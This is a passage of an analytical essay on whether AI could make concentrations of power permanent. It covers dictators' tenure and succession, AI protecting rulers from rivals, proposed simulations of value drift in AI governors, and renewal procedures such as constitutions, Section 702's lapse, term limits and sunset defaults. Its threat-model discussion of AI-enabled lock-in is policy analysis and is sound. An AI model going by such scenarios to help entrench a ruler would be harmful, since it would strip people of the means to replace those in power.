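An average can hide a few very long reigns, though. If nine dictators in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 40 years, the average gain would also be four years, but the tenth dictator is the one who matters for lock-in. Long-serving rulers do seem to be different. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) examined authoritarian leaders since the Cold War, excluding monarchs. Among those who had held power for at least 20 years, the most common way to leave was death in office (31%), followed by popular revolt (24%). Coups removed only 10%. Among those who were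 also at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands, 50% died in office.

The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. This may be because of better medicine or because dictators have become harder to remove. Either way, stopping ageing might now add more years to a dictator's rule than it would have in the past.

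Sandberg's estimate also assumes that the other risks stay the same. Suppose a dictator has an 8% chance each year of losing power to rivals or rebels, and a 2% chance of dying of ageing. He would rule for 10 years on average, or 12.5 if he didn't age. Now suppose AI cuts the risk from rivals and rebels to 0.5%. He would then rule for 40 years on average, or 200 if he didn't age. In this invented example, stopping ageing adds 2.5 years to his rule without AI and 160 years with it. So even if Sandberg's estimate is right for past dictators, it could greatly underestimate the effect of stopping ageing on a dictator whom AI protected from rivals and rebels.

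When a dictator dies in office, his regime usually survives. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, published by Good Authority, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When autocrats left in other ways, the figures were 43% and 32%. In Uzbekistan, for example, power passed smoothly to the prime minister after Islam Karimov died in 2016, although the constitution said it should go to the chairman of the Senate. The people around a dead leader had chosen to support him and want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to agree on a replacement.

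The comparison probably exaggerates how much a peaceful death helps a regime. Revolts and some coups are attempts to destroy the regime, so we should expect fewer regimes to survive them. Still, the figures are evidence against the assumption that a tyranny ends when the tyrant dies.

They don't refute Caplan, because a regime can survive and still change how it behaves. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for 38 years after Stalin died, but never again killed its citizens on the same scale. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng won power, but agrees that both were more reform-minded than the men they followed. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader goes, especially if he had ruled for 20 years or more. Some of this easing may be a return to normal, since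 repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign.

The disagreement is partly about what has to change for control to count as over. Sandberg counts the years a ruler stays in office, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor ask whether his system outlives him, and Caplan cares most about whether his successors share his beliefs. On this evidence, a leader's death often makes a government less cruel without making it easier to remove. Democracy followed the departure of 24% of the leaders who had served at least 20 years, compared with 48% of those who had served less.

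AI could delay a ruler's death, and it could also change what happens afterward. Autocrats often refuse to name a successor for fear that he will become a rival. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan took the risk in 2019, when he gave up the presidency but went on running the country from its Security Council. In January 2022 his chosen successor forced him out. A ruler who could train an AI successor not to take power early would not have this worry.

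A ruler who had replaced his allies with AI might still leave his regime vulnerable when he died. No privileged group would have a reason to hold it together, and the AI systems might have no agreed instructions about whom to obey next. In the past, 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of dictatorships with strong parties or other institutions. His death could be more destabilizing than Stalin's was, unless he had settled the succession in advance.

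### What researchers could test

Researchers cannot run an experiment for a million years, but they could look for drift over shorter periods. They could give many copies of one AI model the same constitution and have each govern a different simulated society for the equivalent of several decades. These experienced copies and fresh copies of the original model would then decide the same difficult cases. A majority vote among the experienced copies would remove most of the drift if they had drifted in random directions, but adding copies would not help if they had all drifted the same way. The researchers should also check whether the drift levelled off in longer simulations or kept growing, since continued growth would be strong evidence against the possibility of permanent control.

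Political scientists could repeat Sandberg's analysis for rulers who had already lasted 20 years, and estimate separately the yearly risk that each cause would end their rule. To test Caplan's view, they could study dictators who died suddenly of natural causes, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with politics. They would need to check whether the regime survived, and compare killings, censorship and economic policy before and after the death. Large improvements would mean that if rulers never died, people could lose an important source of relief from repression and bad policy.

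It will be harder to find out whether one power could stay dominant. The best evidence now is the gap between the leading country in AI and the next. If the gap stayed at a few months as AI took over more of the research, Hanson's doubts would look stronger. If it grew from months to years, other countries would have reason to seek binding limits on the leader while they still had enough power to secure them.

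## What renewal procedures achieve and what they cost

Limits on a leading country, a company or a ruler last only while there is a procedure for enforcing them and replacing the people in charge. Countries have experimented with such procedures for more than two centuries. None of that experience involves advanced AI, but it includes many cases in which a procedure was formally followed and the same people or groups kept power.

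### How long constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated the yearly risk that national constitutions written since 1789 would end. They found that about half are replaced or suspended within 19 years. Jefferson recommended the same lifespan, but the match is a coincidence. He wanted each generation to choose its constitution deliberately, whereas many of these ended because of a coup or because new rulers wanted their own rules.

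Wars and coups only partly explain why some constitutions last longer than others. Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions also tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, more detailed, and made with more groups taking part. Easier amendment probably helps because people can fix a fault without replacing the whole constitution. India has kept its 1950 constitution while amending it more than 100 times. The United States is an exception, since its constitution is among the hardest to amend but is the oldest national one still in use.

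Countries whose parties already cooperate may find it easier both to amend a constitution and to keep it, so the amendment rule may contribute less to a constitution's survival than it seems to. Ginsburg and Melton found in 2015 that the formal difficulty of amendment poorly predicts how often a country amends its constitution, and that the country's past habits predict this better. Lowering the required majority from two-thirds to three-fifths might therefore change little in a country that isn't used to amending. A constitution can also last without making power contestable, since a dictator may keep one that he ignores.

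### Asking voters whether to start again

Fourteen American states come close to Jefferson's plan. Their constitutions require officials to ask voters at regular intervals, without needing the legislature's approval, whether to call a convention to revise the constitution. According to Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention*, eight states hold the vote every 20 years, five every 10 and one every 16.

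Voters nearly always refuse when asked whether to hold a constitutional convention. The last such vote to produce one was in Rhode Island in 1984, and that convention put 14 amendments to voters in 1986, according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral*. Rhode Island voters rejected another convention in 2024. Michigan voters rejected one on 3 November 2026, for the fourth time since 1978. About three-quarters of the votes in an early, partial count were against, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026).

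Uncertainty about the outcome is probably a bigger obstacle to a constitutional convention than money. CBS News' *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention* (2026) put the cost at about $10.2 million for a convention of 148 delegates, or roughly a dollar for each resident. But a convention can reopen any part of the constitution, so a voter who wants one change must put everything else at risk to get it. A vote against a convention is better evidence of consent than the silence Madison relied on, but it doesn't show whether voters like their constitution or only fear what delegates might do to it.

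Officials can also obstruct a vote they have no right to block. Oklahoma's officials have not put the required question on the ballot since 1970. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted yes than no, but the legislatures argued that the proposal needed a majority of everyone who took part in the election. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, compiled by a supporter of conventions, attributes these disputes to vague wording about how to count the majority. Suppose a million people go to the polls, 450,000 vote yes, 400,000 vote no and 150,000 leave the question blank. The yes votes are 53% of the votes cast on the question but only 45% of the people who turned out.

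### When a surveillance power expired

A sunset clause ends a law unless legislators renew it, whereas a convention question leaves the old rules in force if nothing happens. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a recent test of a sunset clause. The law let intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans in touch with a target, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant. Congress passed the law in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

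In April 2026 the House of Representatives failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal of Section 702, and Congress extended it for a few days instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026). The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against considering it. The House rejected another short extension on 11 June, and Section 702 expired the next day.

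Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. A secret court had approved a year of surveillance in March, so collection can run until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, Michigan Public (2026) reported. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Congress had still not restored the law by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), though some members hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

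The transition clause prevented the sudden disorder that Madison feared when laws lapse, but it removed much of the pressure that an expiry date is supposed to create. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) observed that members of Congress seemed in no hurry to act a month after the lapse. The clause also let the government outlast the deadline, because a one-year approval obtained shortly before a law expires allows the government to keep using the law's powers for almost a year afterward.

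Earlier deadlines seem to have achieved something. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal rules for approving searches of Americans' data into law. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. But the court's March 2026 ruling reportedly found that analysts could use search filters to reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires, so the official count may be too low. The government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September by law. It still had not done so in late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Legislators were therefore being asked to renew the power without access to some of the best evidence about its use.

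The deadline also gave leverage to people whose demands had little to do with surveillance. The House attached a ban on a central bank digital currency to its renewal, and President Trump later said he would oppose renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. Democrats refused to support an extension partly because they objected to the acting intelligence director. Critics had sought a warrant requirement for almost two decades, but it had not become law. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew before the new Congress met, warning that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes the plan to use the defence bill as a way around that reform.

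If Congress does not renew the law before March, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June, two Republican committee chairs suggested drafting an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order might have weaker outside checks than the law, so letting the law expire would not necessarily protect the public better.

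Some laws with sunset clauses do expire. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years, and Congress never restored it. Its supporters thought an obstructive minority had let a good law die. Whether the lapse was a failure depends on one's view of the ban, but it shows that expiry by default can end regulations as easily as it ends state powers.

### Who gains from term limits

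Many American states adopted term limits for legislators in the early 1990s, hoping to replace career politicians with ordinary citizens. John Carey and three colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and published the results in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006). Term limits had almost no effect on the backgrounds or ideologies of the people who won office, but they shifted influence over legislation from party leaders and committee chairs to governors and government agencies.

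These are legislators' own impressions, but they are easy to believe. A newcomer who has never seen a budget through will struggle to tell whether the governor's forecast is honest, and she must leave by the time she has learned. It is less certain that lobbyists gain from this inexperience, as critics often expect, because they also lose the members they have spent years getting to know.

Term limits also weaken legislators' incentive to work for voters. Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall reported in 2022 that state legislators who cannot run again sponsor fewer bills, do less on committees and miss more votes. That same year, Michigan voters replaced limits of six years in the House and eight in the Senate with a 12-year total, which a legislator may serve entirely in one chamber. Members can now stay long enough to learn a subject such as AI regulation, which would be hard to learn in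 six years.

Presidents can try to get around term limits without openly defying the constitution. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Mila Versteeg and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 presidents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay, and none simply ignored the constitution. Most sought to amend it. Others asked a court to reinterpret it, postponed an election, put a loyal substitute in office, or adopted a new constitution and claimed that it restarted the count of their terms.

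Evo Morales of Bolivia used several of these methods. The 2009 constitution set a limit of two consecutive terms, but in 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his first term, which began under the old constitution, didn't count toward it. In 2016 voters narrowly rejected a change to the limit. The court ruled in 2017 that the limit violated politicians' human rights, which allowed Morales to run again in 2019. He resigned that November after a disputed count and mass protests, when the army called on him to step down.

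Versteeg and her colleagues found that public resistance stopped more attempts to evade presidential term limits than courts did. Their results also complicate the case for easy amendment, because amendment helps a constitution survive but is also the method presidents most often use to stay in power. A country could keep amendment easy but prevent any extension from benefiting the president in office when it passes. A president might try to amend that rule first, but he would have to do so openly. Roughly two-thirds of the presidents left without trying to stay, so the limits are still useful.

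### Whether new rules change who holds power

Replacing rulers or rewriting their powers may leave the same group in control. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish legal power, such as the vote, from informal power, which comes from money, organisation and sometimes violence. In their model, whichever side has more of the two combined decides policy, so a group that loses legal power can stay in control if it has enough informal power.

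A small elite will pay for informal power more readily than the public will, for the reason Olson gave about interest groups. Citizens therefore rely mainly on legal power and on protests whose strength nobody can predict. If a reform gives citizens the vote, the elite's lead shrinks, and members who had stopped paying for lobbyists or militias find it worth paying for more.

In a simplified version, let θ be the elite's total spending, φ the influence that each unit of spending buys, and η the advantage citizens get from democracy. The elite's lead is x = φθ − η. A larger lead makes victory more likely, by f(x) for each small increase, and each member gains R from a victory. Members keep spending until the next unit would gain them exactly what it costs:

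φ × f(x) × R = 1

Because η enters this condition only through x, the lead that satisfies it is the same before and after democracy. The elite restores that lead by spending η/φ more. If democracy gives citizens 10 points of power and each $1 million buys the elite two points, the elite spends another $5 million and wins as often as before, so citizens get no better policies.

The result doesn't hold if the democratic advantage is so large that the elite doesn't find it worth offsetting. Democracy then brings real change. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of successful offsetting is the American South after the Civil War, where freed men gained the vote but landowners kept control of their labour through violence and, later, laws that took the vote away.

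If the model is right, reformers should worry less about formal rights and more about the cost of informal power and what it can win. Limits on campaign money lower φ. Michigan voters approved some of these limits by a large majority on the day they rejected a convention. AI could raise φ by making lobbying and propaganda cheaper. The elite would then choose a larger lead and win more often, even if no law changed. AI might also help citizens organise, but this version of the model leaves that out.

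Evidence from political families supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Political Dynasties* (2009), Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Jason Snyder studied the US Congress since 1789. To separate the effect of holding office from the effect of family talent or wealth, they compared members who narrowly won their first re-election with members who narrowly lost. The winners were more likely to have a relative enter Congress later, so holding power helped a family gain more of it. But the proportion of members from political families has fallen over the long run, so dynasties can decline without a revolution.

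Under term limits, an incumbent's seat may pass to a relative. Pablo Querubín found that after the Philippines introduced term limits in 1987, political families kept their hold on office, partly because relatives replaced incumbents and partly because incumbents ran for other posts.

The Chinese Communists took landowners' property, and during the Cultural Revolution they closed schools and attacked privileged families. Alberto Alesina and colleagues traced the results in *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), using archives, census data and household surveys. The policies made people more equal for a time, but the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. Their families had passed on skills and attitudes, and their kinship networks had survived.

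This study measures income and education, not who governs China. The Communist Party replaced the old rulers, and a 16% advantage is small compared with the advantage a landlord had over a landless labourer. Changing who holds office can redistribute a great deal of power, but it does so less reliably when the old group keeps the knowledge or money its influence rested on. An AI company that lost its legal privileges but kept its models, engineers and data centres would be in that position.

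The procedures fail in different places, which is a reason to use more than one of them.

| Procedure | Trigger | Who can block it | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment | A proposal with enough support | A minority large enough to deny the required majority | Less certainty about basic rules | Rulers use it to extend their own power |
| Automatic convention vote | A date set in the constitution | Officials who don't hold the vote or who dispute the count | Every existing right is at risk | Voters refuse to reopen everything |
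| Sunset clause | An expiry date | Any group able to stall renewal | Repeated bargaining and sudden gaps | Old orders continue, or a good law lapses |
| Legislative term limit | A set number of years in office | Legislators with the power to change the limit | Lost experience | Influence moves to the executive |
| Presidential term limit | The end of the last permitted term | A president with a friendly court or legislature | Voters lose a leader they may want | Amendment, reinterpretation or a loyal substitute |
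| Right to go to court if an agency doesn't act | A missed deadline | An agency that rushes out a bad decision | More lawsuits | Judges lack the expertise to decide |

### Emergency powers and technical choices

A government might respond to an AI attack by taking emergency power to seize data centres or order companies to hand over their models. An expiry date would be the natural safeguard, and Section 702 shows that it must cover orders as well as the law behind them. If the power lasts 90 days and each order lasts a year, an order signed on the last day would remain in force until about 15 months after the power began.

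When emergency powers expire, the government also keeps whatever it acquired under them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. It calls them a centre of power because they shape what others can do, without claiming that they are persons. On this view, a state that obtains a copy of a powerful model gains power over its citizens as well as over the company. Ending the emergency should therefore require officials to delete the copy and let an outside inspector confirm the deletion. Otherwise the state would keep that added power after the law returned to normal.

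A safeguard may also depend on an agency that stops doing its job. Engineers call it "graceful degradation" when a system keeps working after a part fails, as when an airliner lands after losing an engine. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* applies the idea to American AI policy, much of which has relied on the executive branch. President Biden's executive order on AI, for instance, lasted only until the first week of the Trump administration.

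One of the article's examples is the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee punished for reporting a danger would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go straight to a federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. Officials could therefore delay the case, but could not block it by never making a decision. They could still issue a hasty, badly reasoned decision just before the deadline, but that would put their position on record. The article also recommends that Congress have its own technical experts, as it did from 1972 until it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Spreading authority this way has a drawback, according to the article, because it can slow a future government with good policies.

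A renewal procedure doesn't help if the important decision has moved somewhere the procedure doesn't cover. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace this problem through ad blockers and three other technologies that act for users. Publishers sued in Germany to stop ad blocking, and the courts ruled it lawful. But an ad blocker also depends on what the browser lets it do. In 2019 Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions that replaced a flexible way of intercepting web requests with a more limited one. The court rulings still stood, but ad blockers could do less in Chrome.

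Google, which sells a great deal of advertising, said the change would improve security and speed. Both reasons had some basis, since malicious extensions could abuse the old method, and about 90% of the blocking rules on one popular list went unused in typical browsing. Developers disagree about how much blocking ability they lost. Firefox kept the old method, so users who objected could switch to it. Gamba and colleagues argue that a dispute about what users may block became an engineering decision in which users had no formal say.

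People may not notice that they have lost the ability to challenge or replace a system, because the service can improve at the same time. Spam filters now keep inboxes much cleaner, yet the organised ability to challenge how companies filter email has collapsed. The benefits office in the invented case likewise made accurate decisions, but it had nobody left who could replace the software.

Gamba and colleagues see the same pattern beginning with AI agents. In late 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to connect to tools and data, and major AI providers have adopted it. Anthropic has since given it to an industry foundation whose governing board consists of platform providers, and where user groups have no formal standing. Even if a law guaranteed everyone the right to choose an agent, the protocol could still determine what that agent was able to do.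 The standard is still young, so giving outsiders a right to challenge it now would be much easier than rebuilding it later.

### A licensing body with a five-year expiry

Suppose a legislature creates a body to license the training of any very large AI model, with a charter that expires after five years. By then, the body may deserve to continue, or it may have become a way for established companies to keep out rivals. The legislature would make the right choice if it could vote, but there is a 40% chance that some group blocks the vote.

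Suppose there is a 70% chance that the body deserves renewal and a 40% chance of deadlock either way. Suppose also that ending a good body and keeping a bad one for another five years each cause a loss of 100. If deadlock ends the body, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 28. If deadlock renews it, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12. Default renewal is better here because the body is probably worth keeping. Default lapse would be better if keeping a bad body did more than two and a third times as much harm as losing a good one, or if the harms were equal and the body was more likely to be bad than good.

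The legislature could also choose a fallback under which, for a year after the deadline, existing models would remain subject to their licence conditions but nobody could start training a larger one. If that year causes a loss of 25 whether the body is good or bad, and the legislature settles the matter before the year ends, the results are as follows.

| What happens in a deadlock | Expected loss if the body is good | Expected loss if it is bad | Total |
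|---|---|---|---|
| The body ends at once | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| The body continues for five years | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Licences are frozen for a year | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, so a difference of 2 means little. The larger gain, from 28 to 10, comes from deciding in advance what a lapse will involve. Default renewal also looks worse over time if a bad body gains allies. If the chance of deadlock stays at 40%, the body has a 6% chance of surviving three deadlines. If the chance of deadlock rises to 70% at the second deadline and 90% at the third, the body's chance of surviving all three is 25%.

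People can cause a deadlock deliberately, and the default affects who wants one. If companies may train whatever they like once the charter expires, those that most dislike oversight will try to prevent a vote. If all new training stops instead, they will demand a vote, and people who want a permanent pause will try to prevent it. It makes sense to choose the default that puts the burden on the side better able to obstruct, which is probably the companies. That argument weakens if a foreign rival can overtake them during a year without new training, because the government may then give the companies whatever they ask for.

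If the freeze ends in unrestricted training, companies only have to wait a year. If it lasts until somebody agrees to lift it, it may become permanent. The legislature could instead transfer licensing to an existing regulator after the year is up, so that neither side gains by waiting. This would remove a badly run body more easily than a bad licensing rule, because that regulator would inherit the rule.

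The history of Section 702 suggests further terms for the charter. No licence issued in the body's last months should outlast the frozen year. Auditors should publish their assessment at least six months before the vote, and a court should be able to order its release if the government withholds it. Legislators should vote on the charter separately from unrelated provisions, though a legislature can often waive its own rules when a deal requires it.

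The auditors should also check whether companies have moved their most important choices outside the body's authority. A rule based on model size might not cover a thousand smaller models working together through a shared protocol. If the body could license only single large models, legislators might renew it every five years without noticing that it no longer controlled much.

### Evidence that would help

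The first date to watch is 17 March 2027, when the existing approval for Section 702 runs out. If Congress has not acted and collection actually stops, a sunset clause will have ended a power that the intelligence agencies badly wanted to keep. If the government has found another legal authority for much the same surveillance, that would be strong evidence that expiry dates need to cover a function, not just one law.

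Comparing laws with and without sunset clauses is unreliable, since legislators tend to add the clauses to controversial measures. A legislature could learn more by randomly assigning expiry dates of three, six or nine years to a group of similar AI rules, then recording which rules it corrected, which good ones lapsed and how much each review cost.

To find out whether an AI rule has changed who holds power, researchers would need to track informal influence as well as the rule itself. They could compare companies' lobbying spending, their hiring of former officials and how often they won disputed decisions before and after the rule took effect. If spending rose and the companies soon won as often as before, the result would fit Acemoglu and Robinson's model, whereas continued losses despite the extra spending would suggest that the rule had reduced the companies' power.

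The bodies that set standards for AI agents could publish every formal objection they receive, along with who made it and whether it changed anything. The record would be short today because user groups have no standing to object. Standards bodies could test whether a right to object changes technical decisions or only adds meetings by giving these groups standing on one part of a protocol and comparing that part with the rest after two years.
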